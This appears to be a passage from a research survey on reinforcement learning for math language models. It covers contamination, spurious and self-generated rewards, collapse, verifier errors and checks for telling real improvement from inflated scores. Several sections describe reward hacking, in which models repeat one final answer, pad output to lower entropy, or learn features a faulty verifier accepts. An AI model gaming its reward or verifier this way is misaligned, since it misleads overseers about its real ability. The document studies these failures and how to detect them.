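Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva. Accuracy on the stable problems hardly changed. These layers contribute to the improvement but are not enough to produce it. When only layers 18 to 22 kept their trained weights, accuracy on Minerva was 46%, below that of the untrained model.

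It is less clear that these layers recall memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 1 of the 272 problems in Minerva, yet the resets had much the same effect on Minerva as on MATH-500. Either the partial-prompt test misses most of the contamination in Minerva, or these layers do something other than recall test problems.

The study also turned the activity of selected neurons up or down. At layer 18, this changed accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by about 4 points in either direction. But the method for choosing neurons favoured those that promote the tokens of the correct answer, so turning them up could help the model give that answer whether it had worked it out or remembered it.

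In a more selective test, a classifier first scored each problem for signs of leakage, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons only if the score was high. They intervened on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right. The model then got 19 wrong again but still solved the other 109. The classifier never triggered the intervention on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the unchanged accuracy there does not show that the neurons are irrelevant to new problems.

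Most of these results concern one model and one released checkpoint. Another training run might change different layers, especially since the effects of random rewards vary so much between runs. In a smaller check on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut correct answers on 38 "leaked" problems from 15 to 1, which agrees with the main result. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was mixed. That model also completes partial problems, but when the researchers copied the trained model's activity into the untrained model one layer at a time, the middle layers did not stand out.

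### Gains that memory does not explain

Spurious rewards can also raise scores on problems with no sign of contamination. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on logic puzzles and tested them on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks that depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. Neither model could exactly complete any question in the benchmark's Operation category, even when given the first 80% of it.

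| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Wrong answers | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Format | 37.2% | 68.8% |

Memorised answers probably don't explain Qwen's gain of 26.4 points from random rewards. The Llama result is weaker because the category has 250 problems, so a gain of 8.8 points is only about twice its standard error. Rewarding the format alone also gave nearly the same gain.

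Wu and colleagues suggest that spurious rewards work when the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. Random rewards usually didn't help models that started with little ability, and sometimes made them worse. One exception was SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Qwen's score rose from 1.5% to 10.2%, though the training puzzles came from the same collection.

Other results support this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in some runs, and Chen and colleagues found gains in a distilled Llama model. Even *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a small improvement on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The paper attributes the improvement to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

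Small gains on new benchmarks therefore fit both explanations. Training with random rewards multiplied Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 1.4. The same proportional improvement would add only 3 points on LiveMathBench, where the untrained model scored 7% on a single attempt.

### How much contamination adds

Contamination very probably inflates Qwen's gains on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. But the KOR-Bench and generated-arithmetic results contradict the claim that contamination is the only cause of gains from spurious rewards.

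Memorisation and prompt format can also together affect a model's score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without the official chat template (the standard text placed around a user's message) and 50.6% with it. When the model was given only 60% of each question, the template cut the share of correct answers from 53.6% to 20.2%. Part of this drop occurs because the template marks the fragment as a complete message, so the model is less likely to continue it. But the model may also have memorised solutions that it fails to produce with the template. Training could then raise the score by undoing the template's effect, and part of the resulting score would come from memorisation.

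To measure the effect of contamination directly, researchers need matching models with and without it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, made such pairs from four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on another 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion included five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks.

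The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test problems appeared in pretraining, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. It returned after either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on clean data, and in nearly every comparison the contaminated model scored 2 to 4 points higher. Contamination can therefore have little effect on a base model's score but still raise its score after later training.

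After GRPO, the contaminated models also had a lead, though a smaller one, on related benchmarks they had not seen, whereas supervised fine-tuning produced almost no such lead. The test problems may have been partly useful as good practice material. The leads are small, however. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at an accuracy near 60% the study's 95% interval for a difference is about 3.7 points either way, before allowing for variation between training runs.

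The advantage of 2 to 4 points is much smaller than the 21-point gain in *Spurious Rewards*, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Kocyigit and Yildirim rewarded correct answers, and their models had been trained on only five copies of the test questions, followed by about 23 billion tokens of other text. Qwen may have been trained on many more copies, along with discussions and rewritten versions of the same problems.

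### What contamination does to pass@k

Contamination does not cancel out of a pass@k comparison, even though the base model and its trained version share the same pretraining data. If the base model recalls a memorised solution on even 1% of attempts, it will very probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts. The problem then already counts towards the base model's coverage, so training cannot increase coverage on that problem but can still reduce it. This contamination makes training look more like sharpening.

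The bias can also go the other way. If the base model recalls the solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 2.5% chance of producing it in 256 attempts. If training raises the recall rate to 10%, the trained model will almost certainly produce it, and the comparison will show expansion even though the model has only become better at remembering. Tu and colleagues warn about this case in particular.

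Contamination probably does not explain all the crossovers. Yue and colleagues also found them on Minerva, a benchmark whose questions the smaller Qwen models can rarely complete when given only part of the text. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, every training method compared lowered Qwen's pass@16 on generated arithmetic, though these methods used the model's own judgements as rewards rather than an answer key.

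One result on clean problems supports the view that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. After training with the correct reward on generated expressions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher average reward with one answer than the untrained model did with the best of 16. But 16 attempts is few, and because the reward gives partial credit, some of the improvement could come from more precise decimals rather than newly solved problems.

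Kocyigit and Yildirim scored their models on single attempts. Sampling several hundred attempts per problem from the same model pairs, before and after GRPO, would show directly how much contamination shifts the pass@k curves.

Researchers should check for contamination before reinforcement learning, because later training can hide the signs. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of them, but the finished Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a deliberately contaminated model. Before reinforcement learning, a standard detector separated seen from unseen problems with a score of 91%, where 50% is chance. After 280 steps, it did little better than chance, while the model's benchmark scores kept rising.

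## Training rewards that rise while answers do not improve

Training reward can be as misleading as a contaminated test score, because it can keep rising while the model's answers stay the same or get worse. Papers often conflate average reward on the training problems, accuracy on held-out problems (those kept out of training), and coverage, which is how many problems the model could solve given hundreds of attempts at each. Reward equals accuracy on the training problems only if the grader makes no mistakes. Even then, getting better at those problems may not improve accuracy on new ones, and neither reward nor accuracy measures coverage.

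### Rewarding the most common answer

Some training methods need no answer key. The best known treats the model's most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. The model writes several answers to each problem (32 in their runs).
2. A program groups them by final result and takes the most common result as the label.
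3. Rollouts that match the label earn 1 and the rest earn 0.
4. An ordinary update follows, and the changed model votes again at the next step.

Shao and colleagues' majority-vote reward, which gained 27.1 points, used votes taken once, before training, whereas the labels here change with the model.

Suppose 5 of the 8 rollouts in a group agree on a wrong answer, 2 are right and 1 gives a different wrong answer. GRPO gives each of the 5 an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other 3, including the correct ones, −1.29. The table follows this problem through two updates that each triple the odds of the majority answer. It assumes that the model's initial probability of giving each answer equals that answer's share of the group.

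| | Before | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Pass@8 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The reward rises while accuracy and pass@8 fall. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving only that answer, right or wrong.

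A wrong label does less damage when the model's answers are scattered. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts share a wrong answer, which becomes the label, and the other 6 each give a different wrong answer. Those 6 are still correctly marked wrong, so 6 of the 8 rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the labels but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how far a vote can be trusted by sampling 64 answers per problem and comparing each answer's frequency with its correctness. On 933 AIME problems, answers that appeared 5 times or fewer were mostly wrong, and those that appeared 45 times or more were mostly right. Between those counts, frequency was a poor guide to correctness.

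GRPO makes this worse, because its advantages are largest when few rollouts earn the reward. It therefore reinforces each winning rollout more strongly when the majority answer has only 2 of 8 votes than when it has 7. When Yu and colleagues gave every majority answer the same fixed advantage instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024, a difference of less than two problems, and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. Discarding moderately common answers clearly helped one of three models but barely helped the other two, so it is uncertain how much harm those answers do.

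Even without these changes, majority voting had raised the same model's score from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024 and from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. But this was test-time training, in which the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers, so neither score comes from held-out questions.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm at first

The worked example treats one problem as if it had its own weights, but a real update combines many problems. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) estimate that a problem's own rollouts account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet they estimate that the majority-vote update raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. The wrong votes pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely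 cancelled out, while the correct votes pushed in a shared direction.

After 20 training steps, the model's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard MATH-500 problems where it had previously been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

However, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems was already growing with majority voting, from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 in a matching run with the answer key. On MATH-500, accuracy on one attempt rose nearly as much with majority voting (23.7 points) as with the key (26.2 points), but the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, against 9.9 with the key. Pass@64 on the hardest problems, measured after 10 steps, was about 86% for both. These are short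 runs on one Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training keeps reusing the same problems.

Test-time training can raise rewards without improving answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems across three models and found that accuracy fell on 21.6% of them, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average score still rose, so it must have improved a great deal on the other problems. These figures do not measure coverage, because a problem whose success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.3 has got worse but would still count as solved within a few attempts.

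### Training until accuracy collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 17,398 problems of the DAPO dataset, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own answers. Held-out accuracy, averaged over two AIME sets and AMC, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly three-quarters of the final accuracy from training with the answer key. It then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always match the majority.

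He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drifting from the base model, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in three more Qwen runs, all on MATH.

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems it gets wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses that Qwen2.5-3B wrote after 846 training steps, one to a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and one about the top speed of a wheel. In both, the model derived the correct result in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. A pass@k test would record a loss of coverage, although the model can still produce the solution.

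He and colleagues found that models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did. They then trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly every majority answer was wrong, and scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. Wrong votes canceling out can't easily explain this gain, because almost no correct votes were left to provide a signal. It looks more like the gains from spurious rewards, which can come from better formatting or from a general narrowing of the model's output.

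Some outside checking can prevent a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This worked when the researchers deliberately selected which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward the model for confidence in its answers. Entropy minimisation computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step of an answer and averages it over the answer. The reward is minus that average, so it is highest when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each step. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Another is the probability of the whole answer. None of these methods requires a vote or checks whether the answer is correct.

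Each of these rewards can be maximised without doing any mathematics. For example, if a model adds 200 tokens of repetition, with an entropy of 0.02 each, to a 200-token answer with an average entropy of 0.30, the average falls to 0.16 and a reward for low entropy rises. In He and colleagues' runs, both entropy rewards led to repetition. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, as it had for Mittal and colleagues. Self-certainty and majority voting also failed, but more slowly.

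He and colleagues tested whether such training corrects mistakes by training the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy-based reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, compared these rewards on three models. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

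| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.2% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| Answer key | 75.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Majority vote | 71.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Entropy | 73.2% | 65.0% | 40.5% |
| Self-certainty | 72.5% | 57.0% | 42.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding confidence alone seems to work nearly as well as training with the answer key. But when a run collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on a validation set, and choosing it requires an answer key. Low-temperature sampling alone also raised this model's score by 13 points in Karan and Du's tests. On the harder AIME 2025, training with the answer key raised the model's score from 1.7% to 11.3%, while it scored between 4.2% and 9.0% with the other three rewards. Both confidence rewards made the Llama model worse.

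### When the verifier makes mistakes

Even with an answer key, a verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies also distinguishes random errors, which occur regardless of what the model wrote, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format.

The effect of random errors follows from the average rewards. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the difference matters, and it has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. In general it is

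J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

When J is above zero, training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. At zero the reward is random, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

Models can still improve with a lot of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, versus 75.9% without flips. The model started at 4.8%, far below its usual score, so much of the gain probably came from formatting. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate. In another study, with a fixed training budget and no clipping, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

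Wilson and colleagues compared random and systematic reward errors using updates computed from the same rollouts. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the average update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length turned the update about 73 degrees from the correct direction (a cosine of 0.29). When the rule flipped about 30%, the angle passed 90 degrees, so the update pointed slightly against the correct one.

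Systematic verifier errors do most harm when the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems, and 1% of its rollouts contain a feature that the verifier always accepts. Those rollouts score above average on every problem, so each update makes the feature more common. Once every rollout has the feature, all rewards in a group are equal, so they can't train the model to drop it. Random false positives don't have this effect because they share no feature that the model can learn to repeat.

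Gupta and Joshi report that in controlled arithmetic tasks, one error of this kind cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. A third error, which rewarded the feature only half the time, did no such damage because the model gained too little from it. When a language model was the verifier, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed. In another study, where the reward came from a model that scores reasoning steps, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

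The usual verifiers for math err in the safer direction. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. But J does not measure whether a model can exploit the verifier's errors. A low false positive rate at the start of training offers little protection if the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

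When researchers replaced correct training labels with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Pass@k also fell below the base model's for k above 1, so errors in the answer key can reduce coverage even when the loss in ordinary accuracy looks moderate.

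### Telling the cases apart

The most direct check is to score held-out answers with a second verifier that was not used in training. If the reward rises and this score does not, the model may be exploiting the first verifier, or it may just have adapted to its training problems. Rescoring the training rollouts with the second verifier distinguishes the two, because the model's actual success on those problems rises only if it has adapted to them. The check misses any error that both verifiers share, including a wrong answer key. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, since Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine language-model judges were about as useful as two independent ones.

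Testing a model on problems written after its training data cutoff guards against memorised answers. But if the verifier used in training also grades the test, the results won't reveal whether the model has learned to exploit it, because a trick that works on any question also works on new ones. Testing on new problems also can't show whether the model has improved at mathematics or only at formatting its answers, and sets such as AIME 2025 are too small to show a modest gain.

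Entropy is a poor warning sign. It falls whether a model becomes reliably right or reliably wrong. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster with majority voting than with the answer key, but the collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined wrote high-entropy text before its fixed answer. The number of different final answers in a batch is more informative, because unrelated problems rarely have the same answer. Ye and colleagues saw this number drop as accuracy collapsed, but it would not reveal a model that had settled on a different wrong answer for each problem.

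Lin and colleagues suggest tracking how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one training step to the next, which requires no answer key. In their runs, this rate dropped before accuracy did. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while majority answers were still changing and in 3.3% after they had settled. The majority answer also settles when it is correct, so the rate shows when a consensus has formed but not whether it is right.

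Shao and colleagues recommend a control run with random rewards, which measures how much the model would have gained from a reward with no information. If the new reward produces a similar gain, it has probably taught the model little. The control needs several seeds. No gain in the control does not validate the new reward, since many models never improve with random rewards and a model can beat the control while exploiting its verifier. Testing a second model family helps, but of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

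None of these checks measures coverage. Measuring it still requires comparing pass@k before and after training, with a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer.
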